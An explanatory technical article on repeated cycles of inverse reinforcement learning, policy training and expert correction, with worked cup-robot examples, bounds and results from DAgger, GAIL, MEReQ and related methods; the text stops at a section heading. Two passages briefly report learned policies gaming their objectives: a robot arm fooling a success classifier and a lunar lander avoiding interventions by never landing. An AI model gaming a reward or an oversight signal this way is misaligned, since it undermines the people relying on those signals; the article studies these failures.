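# Repeated cycles of reward recovery, policy improvement and expert correction: does the reward become more general and the policy closer to the expert?

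## What is being repeated, and what would count as progress?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring what someone is trying to achieve from how they behave. The result is a reward function, a rule that scores states or actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning (RL), a programmer supplies the reward function and a computer searches for behaviour that earns a high total score. Some training schemes combine the two by repeatedly inferring a reward from an expert's behaviour, training a system on that reward, and having the expert correct what the system does.

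Two things could improve over the rounds, and either can improve without the other. The system's behaviour could come closer to the expert's, and the inferred reward could become reliable in more situations, including ones that nobody demonstrated.

### A robot that carries cups

A household robot might carry full cups from a kitchen counter to a table. The *state* at any moment includes where the robot stands, how full the cup is and where the cat is lying. The robot picks an *action*, such as a step forward or a turn of the wrist. The *dynamics* are the rule for how actions change the state. They often involve chance, so a fast turn with a full cup usually causes a spill, but not always. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward function might give 10 points for a cup on the table and take away 5 for a spill.

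Later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward that lies t steps ahead by γ^t, so with γ = 0.99 a cup delivered 100 steps from now is worth about 37% of a cup delivered at once. The value of a policy π is its expected discounted total:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

The same total can be sorted by place instead of by time. The *occupancy* of a policy records how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, write it as

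$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr[s_t = s,\ a_t = a \mid \pi]$$

Multiplying each occupancy entry by its reward, summing the results and dividing by 1 − γ gives the policy's value. Two policies with the same occupancy therefore have the same value under every reward function.

The learner in this cycle does not need a body and can be a language model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) defines the state as the text so far, the action as the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the dynamics as appending that token to the text. The reward is missing, so developers have to build it from human data.

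### The three steps

The first step is *reward recovery*. A person carries cups for a week while the robot watches. The designer typically lists some features, such as liquid spilled, seconds taken and distance from the cat, and treats the reward as a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. The computer looks for weights under which the person's behaviour makes sense. This is useful because people often can't state the weights themselves. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote that they could drive competently but could not confidently write down a reward function for driving well.

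*Policy improvement* is ordinary RL on the recovered reward, in simulation or on the real machine.

In *expert correction*, the expert watches the current policy and responds by naming the right action, taking the controls, pressing a stop button or giving a fresh demonstration. This can reveal things that good demonstrations leave out. Someone who never spills doesn't show what to do with a cup that is already tipping, or how much a spill matters. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a grid navigation task that had two areas of high reward. The robot learned little more than the location of the best spot from an expert's efficient path. It estimated the whole reward better from a less efficient path that deliberately visited both areas.

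### The noisy expert

Reward recovery needs an assumption about how the expert's reward turns into behaviour. The simplest is that the expert always does the best thing, but real people wander and slip. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that with imperfect demonstrations there may be no single reward that makes the behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. The usual remedy is the Boltzmann model, in which better actions are more likely but none is certain:

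$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a)\big)$$

Here Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and carrying on from there, and β measures how reliably the expert picks the better option. Suppose the expert is carrying a full cup and can only walk slowly or fast, and walking slowly is worth one point more. The expert walks slowly 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1, and 95% at β = 3.

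The principle of maximum entropy gives one reason to use this formula rather than another curve with the same general shape. The principle is to choose the most spread-out distribution that fits what is known. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) applies it to a person who settles for an expected reward within some margin of the best. The most spread-out distribution that meets this condition is the Boltzmann distribution, and β falls as the margin widens.

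Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives Boltzmann rationality from axioms. He assumes that the odds of choosing one action over another depend only on the difference in their values, regardless of the other available actions, and that better actions are always more likely to be chosen. With three or more actions, the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c must equal the odds of a over c. The function that turns value differences into odds must therefore turn sums into products, and the only increasing functions that do so are exponentials. Pitis offers this as a standard for how an artificial agent should choose, not as a finding about people.

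The axiom about other options is also where the model is most likely to go wrong, because the axiom fails when some options are near-copies of each other. A person who is indifferent between going left and right around the table might do each half the time. If the designer lists two right-hand routes a centimetre apart, a Boltzmann chooser with no preference would go right two times in three. Because the person goes right only half the time, the program infers that they slightly dislike the right-hand side, even though only the list of routes has changed.

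*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points to random-utility models as an alternative to the Boltzmann model. In these models, people always choose the option with the highest utility, but their utilities have been randomly shifted up or down. The two families overlap. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) show that one standard choice of noise, the Gumbel distribution, produces the Boltzmann odds. The Boltzmann model is probably best regarded as a workable default whose errors end up in the recovered reward.

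### Four versions of the cycle

The parts of the cycle come from different papers. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, derived three IRL algorithms and found that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, a difficulty that still affects the field. Abbeel and Ng (2004) alternated between guessing the reward and using RL to train a policy on that guess. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced repeated correction with DAgger, an algorithm in which the expert labels the states that the learner's own policy reached.

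These two cycles are quite different. In Abbeel and Ng's, the expert's demonstrations are fixed at the start, so later rounds add new learner behaviour but no new information about the expert. DAgger collects new expert data in every round, but the learner copies the expert's answers and never infers a reward, so only the question of whether the policy gets closer to the expert applies to it.

Another version of the cycle uses corrections to learn the reward. *MEReQ* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024) starts with a policy that already does its job, but not in the way its supervisor prefers. In one task, a robot arm pushes a wine bottle at any height, and the supervisor wants it to push near the bottom. The supervisor takes over when the arm aims too high and hands back control when satisfied. Treating the supervisor as a Boltzmann expert, the algorithm estimates a *residual* reward, the difference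 between the supervisor's reward and the one implicit in the original policy. It then retrains the policy in simulation and deploys it again, repeating the process until takeovers become rare enough. The algorithm can also treat the early part of each stretch without a takeover as behaviour the supervisor accepts.

Some systems turn takeovers into reward by a fixed rule instead. *Res-HIL* (2026), a method for dexterous robot manipulation, subtracts a penalty from the reward of the last few steps before each takeover. The step i places before the last one loses λρ^i, so with ρ = 0.5 the last three steps lose λ, λ/2 and λ/4, counting back from the takeover. This is a weak form of reward recovery because it penalizes the steps before a takeover without estimating what the supervisor wants.

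With language models, human judgements of outputs often take the place of demonstrations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as Zeng and colleagues describe it, people compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. Under that model, the probability that a person prefers response y to response y′ is

$$\Pr(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

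which is the Boltzmann model with two options and β = 1. RL then trains the language model on the fitted reward. The standard pipeline goes through these stages once; it becomes a cycle when people also judge the outputs of the newly trained model. The judge need not be able to write the better response, only to recognise it.

| Version | New in each round | Reward learned? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
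| Fixed demonstrations | The learner's behaviour; nothing from the expert | Yes | Abbeel and Ng |
| Corrections, no reward | Expert's actions in states the policy reached | No | Ross and colleagues |
| Corrections feed the reward | Takeovers, and stretches without them | Yes | Chen and colleagues |
| Judgements replace demonstrations | Comparisons of the latest outputs | Yes | Repeated RLHF |

### Measuring the policy

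The most direct measure of closeness to the expert is the *value gap*, which is the expert's expected total reward minus the learner's, both scored by the true reward. Measuring it requires knowing the true reward, which in practice means using a simulated expert. Chen and colleagues built one for the bottle task. Over runs of 100 steps, their expert averaged −115.9 and the policy from their method averaged −140.5, a gap of about 25 points. A variant of DAgger came within 42 points of the expert, and plain maximum-entropy IRL from a random starting policy came within 115. Individual runs varied widely (the standard deviation for their method was about 31), so the ordering is more informative than the exact gaps.

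Researchers can't compute the gap when the expert is a real person, so they use the *intervention rate*, the share of time steps during which the expert is in control. This is easy to record, but a low rate doesn't always mean that the policy has learned the task. Pronovost and colleagues trained a simulated lunar lander under a supervisor that stopped it when it descended too fast near the ground. A method that only tried to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground altogether, so it never landed. A cup robot could similarly avoid interventions by leaving the cups on the counter.

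Their analysis explains when this happens. The intervention rate is a weighted sum over the occupancy, and many occupancies may share the lowest possible rate. If each state has one correct action and the expert intervenes at every departure from it, only the expert's occupancy has the lowest rate. But if the expert intervenes only at a single dangerous move, a huge range of policies achieve that rate, many of them useless. So a falling intervention rate is good evidence of a shrinking value gap only when the expert intervenes readily.

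### Measuring the reward

The *retraining test* checks whether the final recovered reward is good by training a new policy on it from scratch and scoring that policy by the true reward. Starting from scratch matters because the old policy may behave well thanks to earlier rewards or its starting point, and it may never have visited the states where the current reward is wrong. A new policy is trained to reach high scores wherever they occur, including in those states. In an example on Robohub, a robot had to push a green object onto a red marker, with a classifier's estimate of success as its reward. The robot found a peculiar arm movement that the classifier scored at 1.0, meaning certain success, while the object was not on the marker.

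A poor result can also come from poor RL. The sensible control is to train another policy on the true reward, with the same algorithm and budget, and compare the two policies.

*Transfer* is a harder test. It measures how well a policy trained on the recovered reward performs, again by the true reward, in an environment that wasn't used to recover it. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed their learned driving policies on a new stretch of highway, which is a fairly small change. Slippery tyres or a different set of roads would test the reward harder.

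A policy can match the expert's performance even when the learned reward is wrong. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's value is the same weighted sum of its discounted feature totals, so a learner whose totals match the expert's also matches the expert's value, whatever the true weights are. Abbeel and Ng based their guarantee on this fact and stated that their algorithm need not recover the true reward. Suppose the cat always sleeps by the right-hand wall and the person always carries cups along the left. A reward for avoiding the cat and a reward for avoiding the right-hand wall both produce a perfect copy of the person while the cat stays there, but they can favour different paths once it moves.

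In the reverse failure, a robot could have exactly the right reward and still spill the coffee because it has not practised enough with full cups. Its value gap would be large, and more RL would close it, but more expert data about the reward would not.

Studies that run all three steps and measure both outcomes are rare. Chen and colleagues run all three, but the intervention rates, feature distributions and total rewards they compare all measure the policy. Most of the evidence on whether the reward improves comes from experiments on parts of the cycle.

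## Does the policy reach the expert when the demonstrations are fixed?

Even with fixed demonstrations, as in Abbeel and Ng's cycle, the learner can in theory perform about as well as the expert if there are plenty of demonstrations, the true reward is among the candidates and the learner can do what the task requires. But this performance usually comes from a mixture of the policies from all the rounds. The last policy alone can be far from the expert, and the last reward can be uninformative.

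### The projection algorithm

Abbeel and Ng used *apprenticeship learning* to mean learning to perform as well as a demonstrator whose reward nobody has written down. They write the value of a policy π as w · μ(π), where w is the vector of the reward's feature weights and μ(π) is the vector of the policy's expected discounted feature totals, called its *feature expectations*. If the learner's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's, its value is within ε of the expert's for every w whose entries have absolute values summing to at most 1.

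The simpler of their two algorithms works as follows:

1. Average the feature totals over the demonstrations to estimate the expert's feature expectations, μ_E.
2. Pick any policy, measure its feature expectations, and make them the current point, μ̄.
3. Set the reward weights to w = μ_E − μ̄. Stop if the length of w is at most ε.
4. Use RL to find the best policy for this reward, and measure its feature expectations, μ.
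5. Draw the line through μ̄ and μ, move μ̄ to the point on the line nearest to μ_E, and go back to step 3.

Step 5 is the projection. The point μ̄ is always a weighted average of the feature expectations found so far. A robot can produce any such average by picking one of the stored policies at random at the start of each trip and following it throughout.

Suppose the cup-carrying robot crosses a floor that is part carpet and part tile, and the two features are the shares of discounted time it spends on each. The expert's feature expectations are (0.6, 0.4). The robot's first policy stays on the carpet, at (1, 0), so the reward weights are (−0.4, 0.4). RL then finds the policy that stays on the tiles, at (0, 1). The line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) passes through (0.6, 0.4), so μ̄ now equals the expert's feature expectations. A robot can match them by using the carpet policy on 60% of trips and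 the tile policy on 40%. The next weight vector is (0, 0), so the algorithm stops.

The last policy by itself is further from the expert than the first one, at a distance of 0.85 compared with 0.57. If the true reward is one point for time on the carpet, the expert and the mixture both earn 0.6 and the last policy earns nothing. The final reward scores every policy the same, so a new robot trained on it could learn any policy. A new robot trained on the previous reward would stay on the tiles.

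Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* usefully treats the "reward function" in this algorithm as a classifier that separates the expert from all the policies found so far. Once the mixture of those policies matches the expert, the classifier can no longer separate the two.

### How many rounds, and how many demonstrations?

Abbeel and Ng proved that with k features the algorithm stops after at most

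$$n = O\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\right)$$

rounds. The proof shows that each round shrinks the distance to the expert by at least a fixed factor for as long as the distance exceeds ε.

The bound is very loose. Abbeel and Ng's driving simulation had 15 features, and the inequality in the proof allows about 11,000 rounds to get within 0.1 of the expert, with features measured as shares of time. They ran 30 rounds and then picked a policy by inspection. One author had demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. In the "nice" style, the demonstrator and the learned policy both spent about 60% of the time in the right lane and almost never collided. The match was rougher for the "nasty" style, which meant hitting as many cars as possible. The demonstrator spent 47% of the time in the right lane and the learned policy 58%. Nobody had specified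 a true reward for any style, so these figures measure similarity of behaviour, not a value gap.

A second bound covers the number of demonstrations. For the same accuracy with 95% confidence, it requires about 19,000 trajectories, while the experiment used one per style. This bound is just as pessimistic, but it reflects a real limit, since extra rounds bring the learner closer to the *recorded* average. If the person usually spends 60% of the time on carpet but spent 70% there during the week of recording, the algorithm converges on 70%, however many rounds it runs.

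### The cycle as a game

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, recast the problem as a zero-sum game. One player chooses a policy. The other chooses a reward function, and tries to make the policy look as bad as possible compared with the expert. Writing J(π, f) for the value of policy π under reward f, the game is

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{f}\ \big[J(\pi_E, f) - J(\pi, f)\big]$$

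A policy that keeps this worst-case gap small is close to the expert under every reward in the class, including the true reward if the class contains it.

Whether the policy reaches the expert depends on how the reward player chooses rewards. Suppose it always picks the reward under which the latest policy falls furthest short of the expert. The carpet policy leads to a reward for tiles, which leads to the tile policy, which leads to a reward for carpet, and the cycle repeats. The average of these policies spends 50% of its time on carpet, so it never reaches the expert's 60%.

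Adding up the gaps from all the rounds so far works better. The table shows this for the same floor. The weight on tiles is always the negative of the weight on carpet, so the sign of the weight in the row above determines each policy.

| Round | Policy | Expert's carpet share minus policy's | Accumulated weight on carpet | Average carpet share so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carpet | −0.4 | −0.4 | 100% |
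| 2 | Tiles | +0.6 | +0.2 | 50% |
| 3 | Carpet | −0.4 | −0.2 | 67% |
| 4 | Tiles | +0.6 | +0.4 | 50% |
| 5 | Carpet | −0.4 | 0 | 60% |

After five rounds the average matches the expert exactly, although no single policy does.

Accumulating the gaps is a *no-regret* method. A player's regret is the difference between its total result and the total it would have got from the best single choice repeated in every round. A no-regret method makes the average regret per round shrink to zero, whatever the opponent does. With gradient steps of a suitable size, average regret falls in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds.

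Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a short proof that such a method brings the average policy to the expert's level. In round t the reward player chooses f_t, and RL answers with a policy π_t that does at least as well as the expert under f_t. Let π̄ be the equal mixture of all T policies. For any reward r in the class,

$$
\begin{aligned}
J(\pi_E,r)-J(\bar\pi,r) &= \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J(\pi_E,r)-J(\pi_t,r)\big]\\
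&\le \max_{f}\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J(\pi_E,f)-J(\pi_t,f)\big]\\
&= \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J(\pi_E,f_t)-J(\pi_t,f_t)\big]+\text{average regret}\\
&\le \text{average regret}
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line holds because the maximum is taken over a set of rewards that includes r. The third line is the definition of regret. The last line follows because each π_t does at least as well as the expert under f_t, so no term in the sum is positive.

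The second line fails if the true reward lies outside the class. Suppose the goal of each trip is to visit both surfaces, which the expert always does. The 60/40 mixture matches the expert's feature expectations perfectly but fails every time, since each of its trips stays on one surface. When a weighted sum of the features only approximates the true reward, Abbeel and Ng showed that the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest error in any state.

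The proof also doesn't cover the last policy or the last reward. At least one of the T policies must do as well as their average under the true reward, but which one depends on what that reward is. It is the carpet policy if the true reward favors carpet, and the tile policy if it favors tiles. Abbeel and Ng therefore suggested that a designer could test the candidates by hand, and showed that k + 1 of them are enough.

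### Doing better than the expert

An apprentice that matches the expert's feature expectations is guaranteed to do almost as well as the expert but, as Syed and Schapire put it, "also almost as badly".

Their own algorithm removes the upper limit by assuming that the designer knows the sign of each feature, for example that deliveries and dry floors are good. The reward player then chooses only non-negative weights. If some policy delivers more cups than the expert and keeps the floor drier, it beats the expert whatever the weights are, and the algorithm searches for such a policy. The improvement comes from the designer's knowledge of the signs, not from extra information about the expert.

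After each round, the algorithm multiplies each feature's weight by a factor that is smaller the better the learner did on that feature, so weight shifts towards the features on which the learner lags. The number of rounds grows with ln k, where k is the number of features, instead of with k ln k as in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. For 15 features and the accuracy used above, the two formulas give about the same number of rounds. For 1,000 features, Abbeel and Ng's gives about 1.2 million and Syed and Schapire's about 28,000.

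### A version in which the reward settles

The final reward in the carpet example is zero because RL always returns the single best policy, and only a zero reward is compatible with a mixture of two extremes. Maximum-likelihood IRL instead assumes the expert's choices follow a Boltzmann distribution and looks for the reward that makes the observed choices most probable. Zeng and colleagues formulate the problem of learning a reward from demonstrations this way.

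Suppose that for each trip the expert chooses between carpet and tiles, and picks carpet 60% of the time. With β = 1, those 60 to 40 odds correspond to a reward advantage for carpet of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The algorithm can start with an advantage of zero and, in each round, add the expert's carpet share minus the current policy's share. After ten rounds the policy picks carpet 59.4% of the time and the advantage is 0.38. With more rounds, the policy converges to the expert's 60% and the advantage to about 0.41.

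The same update works in longer tasks. Under the Boltzmann model, the log-probability of an action is Q(s,a) − V(s), where V(s) is the value of being in state s and both quantities include a bonus for randomness. Adding these terms along a discounted trajectory cancels almost all the V terms. What remains of the expected log-likelihood is the expert's total reward minus the value at the start, and its gradient with respect to the weights is

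$$\nabla L(w) = \mu_E - \mu(\pi_w)$$

So the direction that makes the demonstrations more likely is exactly the gap between the expert's features and the learner's.

This gives a finite-time guarantee. With a weighted-sum reward, L is concave, and for gradient ascent with a suitable step size, the smallest gap over T rounds satisfies

$$\min_{t\le T}\ \lVert \mu_E-\mu(\pi_t)\rVert \ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2BD}{T}}$$

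where B limits how fast the gradient can change and D is how far the starting log-likelihood falls short of the best possible. Quadrupling the rounds halves the guaranteed gap. The result assumes that RL solves each round exactly. If the reward is a neural network, L is no longer concave, and a small gradient means only that no small adjustment to the network would separate the learner from the expert.

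The figure of 0.41 depends on the noise model. With β = 2 the same choices would imply an advantage of about 0.2. If the expert has no preference between the surfaces and follows a 60/40 habit, the model infers an advantage that does not exist. Another weakness, noted by Zeng and colleagues, is that the model assumes a complete list of the available choices. Adding the same constant to both surfaces would also leave the expert's choices equally likely, so even a converged reward is only one of many that explain those choices equally well.

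### Full solutions and small steps

Researchers classify these methods by which player, the reward or the policy, changes gradually. *Efficient Interactive Learning* (Swamy, 2026) calls a method *dual* if the reward changes gradually and RL finds the best policy for each new reward. The table above follows a dual method. In a *primal* method, the policy changes gradually and the reward player chooses its best response to each new policy.

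In dual methods, the policy jumps between extremes, as in the table. Swamy's remedy is to add a bonus for randomness to the RL step, as maximum-likelihood IRL does. The best policy then shifts smoothly with the reward, and the designer gets one usable policy instead of a mixture.

A primal method can avoid the mixture in another way. Each round yields the current policy's worst-case gap over all rewards in the class. If the average gap is small, at least one round's gap is small, and the designer can pick the policy with the smallest gap without knowing the true reward. This works only if the reward player finds the worst case, which a neural network trained for a few steps may not do.

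The best-known primal method is GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016. In each round, the current policy acts in the environment to produce a fresh batch of state-action pairs. A neural network classifier then learns to distinguish these pairs from the expert's. Finally, the policy takes a small RL step towards pairs that the classifier rates as expert-like.

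An ideal classifier would rate a pair as coming from the expert with probability

$$D(s,a)=\frac{d^{E}(s,a)}{d^{E}(s,a)+d^{\pi}(s,a)}$$

where d^E and d^π are the occupancies of expert and learner. If the learner succeeds completely, the classifier gives 50% to every pair that either of them visits. The reward is then constant, so a new policy trained from scratch on it would have nothing to learn from. This is the zero vector of the carpet example again, with a neural network in place of two weights.

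### The cost of exploration

All these methods need the learner to act in the environment many times, which is slow in simulation and risky on a real robot. *Behavioural cloning* avoids this by training a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state, as in ordinary supervised learning. But one wrong step can take the robot to a state that no demonstration covers, where more errors follow. Swamy shows that if a method matches the expert to within ε per step using only recorded states, its total loss over T steps can grow as εT². For methods that run the learner and match rewards, the loss grows at most as εT, so the worst-case loss on a 100-step task is a hundred times smaller.

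Closing that gap can take an enormous amount of search. Ren and colleagues describe a tree-shaped task in which the learner turns left or right at every step and the reward is zero except at one endpoint. With 20 steps there are more than a million endpoints, and in the worst case RL has to search them all. A dual method may have to repeat the search each time the reward changes. GAIL's small steps don't remove the problem, because the policy still has to find the rewarding states eventually.

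Much of this search is unnecessary. The last line of the no-regret proof only requires each policy to do as well as the expert under the current reward, and the expert is often far from optimal for that reward. Under the weights (−0.4, 0.4), the expert scores −0.08 and the all-tile policy scores 0.4. Any policy that spends at least 40% of its time on tiles would satisfy the proof, so the policy did not need to spend all its time there. Ren and colleagues showed that it is even enough for the policies to compete with the expert on average over the rounds.

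Hybrid IRL mixes the expert's data into the RL step. In one version, HyPE, the learner estimates action values from both its own experience and the demonstrations, so it has examples of good states from the start. A second version, HyPER, also learns a model of the dynamics and trains the policy in it, often starting from states that the expert visited. Starting the model from such a state is easier than placing a real robot halfway through a manoeuvre.

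On simulated walking tasks with 64 demonstrations and occasional random actions, both versions reached expert performance with less interaction than the earlier methods. In a large maze that a four-legged robot had to cross, every earlier interactive method that Ren and colleagues tried scored zero. HyPE scored above zero but did worse than behavioural cloning. HyPER beat cloning, and reached cloning's level with about a tenth of the real interaction that HyPE needed when it could also restart from expert states. These experiments show that staying near the expert reduces the interaction needed for the search. They measure only the policy, so they leave open whether the reward would be useful to a new learner.

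### Pretraining the policy and the reward

Another way to save interaction is to begin with behavioural cloning and then switch to a GAIL-style method. Several groups have found that this helps surprisingly little, because the cloned policy gets worse soon after the switch.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trace the problem to the reward. The cloned policy starts out good, but the reward starts out random, so the first updates change the policy in arbitrary directions. Their fix is to use the cloned policy to set the starting reward as well, with r(s,a) = log π(a|s), so that actions the expert would probably take get a high reward.

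The choice has a justification if the expert is a Boltzmann chooser. In a task with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, the expert's log-probabilities satisfy

$$\log \pi_E(a\mid s) = r^*(s,a) - V(s) + \mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

where r\* is the true reward and s′ is the next state. Along a trajectory, the V terms cancel except at the start, and all policies start from the same distribution of states. The difference in value between any two policies is therefore the same under log π_E as under the true reward. The cancellation relies on the dynamics of this particular environment.

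Xu and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated control tasks. Pretraining only the policy was about as fast as no pretraining, and was unstable on two of the tasks. Pretraining both the policy and the reward was faster and steadier. On four tasks, the method came close to expert performance with far fewer interactions than existing methods, though each result comes from only three runs.

Their bound on the value gap also separates the effect of more rounds from that of more demonstrations. For K rounds, N demonstrations, S states, A actions and H steps, and leaving out logarithms and constant multiples, it is

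$$\frac{C\,SA\,H^2}{KN}+\sqrt{\frac{SA\,H^2}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{SA\,H^4}{KN}}$$

where C measures how much more often the cloned policy visits some states than the expert does. The first and last terms shrink as the rounds go on. The middle term contains no K, so only more demonstrations can reduce it.

The reward may well be most informative at the beginning. In the algorithm Xu and colleagues analyse, each later round uses a completely new reward, whichever one best separates the current learner from the demonstrations. The starting reward approximates the expert's preferences, but it guides only one policy update before the next reward replaces it.

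### When no available policy matches the expert

So far the learner has been able to match the expert. Suppose instead that the robot slips on tiles and can spend at most 20% of its time there. The closest it can get to the expert's (0.6, 0.4) is (0.8, 0.2). If the reward for tiles is one point, the robot falls short of the expert by 0.2, however many rounds are run.

In this case, the projection algorithm stalls with weights of (−0.2, 0.2) and never meets a strict stopping rule. If the reward player adds up the gaps, the weight on tiles grows without limit. The reward reflects what the robot cannot do, so someone who read it as a description of the expert's wishes would wrongly conclude that the expert loves tiles. The expert spends more time on carpet.

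Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, study this situation, which is common in practice. A human driver can read hand gestures that a car's sensors miss, and a humanoid robot doesn't have human joints. With unlimited demonstrations, their bound on the value gap after n rounds is

$$V(\pi_E)-V(\bar\pi)\ \le\ H\epsilon_\Pi + H^2\epsilon + H\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal R|}{n}}$$

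Here H is the number of steps, ε is the error of the RL solver and |𝓡| is the number of candidate rewards. ε_Π measures how far the available policies fall short of the best possible improvement at the states the expert visits, in the worst case over policies and rewards. Better RL reduces the middle term and more rounds reduce the last one, but neither changes ε_Π. With H = 100, ε_Π = 0.01 and about 22,000 candidate rewards, the last term falls from 10 after 1,000 rounds to 1 after 100,000, while the first remains at 1.

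Finding the best available policy can also be hard. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a lower bound showing that, without further assumptions, the number of queries can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the learner can ask how good each action would be for the expert. They also describe a method that needs relatively few demonstrations but compares every pair of policies, which is infeasible for neural networks.

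Practising from the expert's states, the usual shortcut, can backfire when the robot can't reach them. A robot that practises a slam dunk from just below the rim learns nothing useful if it can't jump that high. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues recommend also practising from states the robot can reach, such as those in recordings of a mediocre robot with the same body. In their control experiments, this data helped more when it better covered the states that the best available policy would visit.

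The floor on the learner's gap to the expert can be lower than a comparison of individual actions suggests. Swamy shows that the learner doesn't have to resemble the expert if it can closely follow another policy that performs about as well, making only mistakes from which that policy could recover. A robot that can't hold two cups at once might match a waiter's deliveries by using a tray, if no reward in the class penalises trays.

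## What do fresh expert corrections add?

Expert corrections can show a learner what to do in situations the expert never got into, which extra rounds on the same recordings can't do. Corrections often improve the policy a great deal. They also carry information about the reward, but many of the algorithms that collect them never extract it.

### How small mistakes compound

Suppose the cup robot copies its expert but picks a wrong action 1% of the time, on a trip of 100 steps. If each mistake loses the robot one point and has no other effect, it loses one point per trip on average. But suppose the first mistake takes it off the recorded path, and every action after that is wrong too. The chance that it has gone wrong by step k is 1 − 0.99^k, and adding this up over 100 steps gives an expected loss of about 37 points. On a trip twice as long, the expected loss is about 114 points, roughly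 three times as much.

This is *compounding error*, and it is why the loss from behavioural cloning can grow as εT² over T steps. Ross and colleagues state that bound for a policy that errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits, when the loss per step is at most one point. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100 points, which is no lower than the maximum possible loss over 100 steps.

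A better bound is available if ε is instead the error rate in the states that the *learner* visits. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Then

$$\text{cost of the learner} - \text{cost of the expert} \ \le\ uT\epsilon$$

To see why, suppose the learner controls the first t steps and the expert does the rest. Giving the learner one more step changes the cost only if the two would act differently there, and the change is at most u. The expected number of disagreements over all T steps is Tε, so letting the learner control every step adds at most uTε to the cost. With the same numbers as before, the loss is at most 1 point if u = 1 and at most 5 if u = 5.

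How much the second bound improves on the first depends on whether mistakes are recoverable. An expert driver can bring a car back from the edge of the lane in a few steps, which keeps u small. But if one mistake, such as smashing a cup, can ruin the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and the second bound is no better than the first.

### The DAgger loop

The second bound needs a low error rate in the states that the learner reaches, and nobody knows in advance which states those are. DAgger finds them by running the learner:

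1. Train a policy to copy the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and retrain the policy on everything.
5. Go back to step 2. After the last round, keep the policy that does best in validation.

In early rounds, the expert can also make some of the decisions while the policy runs. Otherwise, a poor policy may fill the data with states that a better policy would never reach.

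This is a no-regret method, like those for fixed demonstrations, but it uses the accumulated data to update the policy instead of the reward. Each retraining chooses the policy that would have done best over all the rounds so far. Ross and colleagues prove a guarantee for suitable loss functions and enough data in each round. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies has an error rate, in the states it visits itself, close to that of the best single policy on all the collected data. If even that best policy is poor, for example because the robot's cameras miss something the expert can see, more rounds won't help.

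DAgger was tested on a racing game in which a kart can fall off a track floating in space. A human player supplied the steering labels for one lap per round. After 5 rounds the kart almost never fell, and after 15 it never did. A policy trained only on the human's own laps didn't improve with more data, because the laps were all similar and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake.

In a Super Mario game, the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so a policy that had only copied its play often got stuck right up against one. DAgger's policies learned to get free. They covered about 3,000 units of stages averaging about 4,250, which is a clear improvement but well short of finishing every stage. (A method called SAILOR also does without a human corrector, and uses search instead.)

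The benefit was much smaller in a handwriting task, where the program read a word one letter at a time and used its guess at each letter to help with the next. Accuracy rose from 83.6% with ordinary training to 85.5% with DAgger. In this task, an early mistake affects only a small part of the later input, so DAgger has fewer compounding errors to prevent.

DAgger never infers a reward, so the kart's controller contains no score for being on the track or finishing quickly. On a slippery track the right steering might be different, and there would be no reward to retrain on. Ross and colleagues suggested, as future work, using the loop to learn a cost function for a planner, which would add reward recovery to the cycle.

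### Taking over the controls

Experts find it awkward to label actions while the machine is moving. A driver, for example, finds it hard to say how they would steer when their steering doesn't affect the car. HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) lets the expert take over instead, and the policy then learns to copy what the expert did while in control.

Copying the expert's actions during a takeover ignores the information in its timing. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong et al., 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A policy that copies the driver learns to brake at the last moment, when it should learn to avoid getting so close. Two kinds of algorithm try to use more of the information. One infers a reward from what the expert does during a takeover, and the other treats the takeover itself as a penalty.

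### MEReQ: a reward fitted to the takeovers

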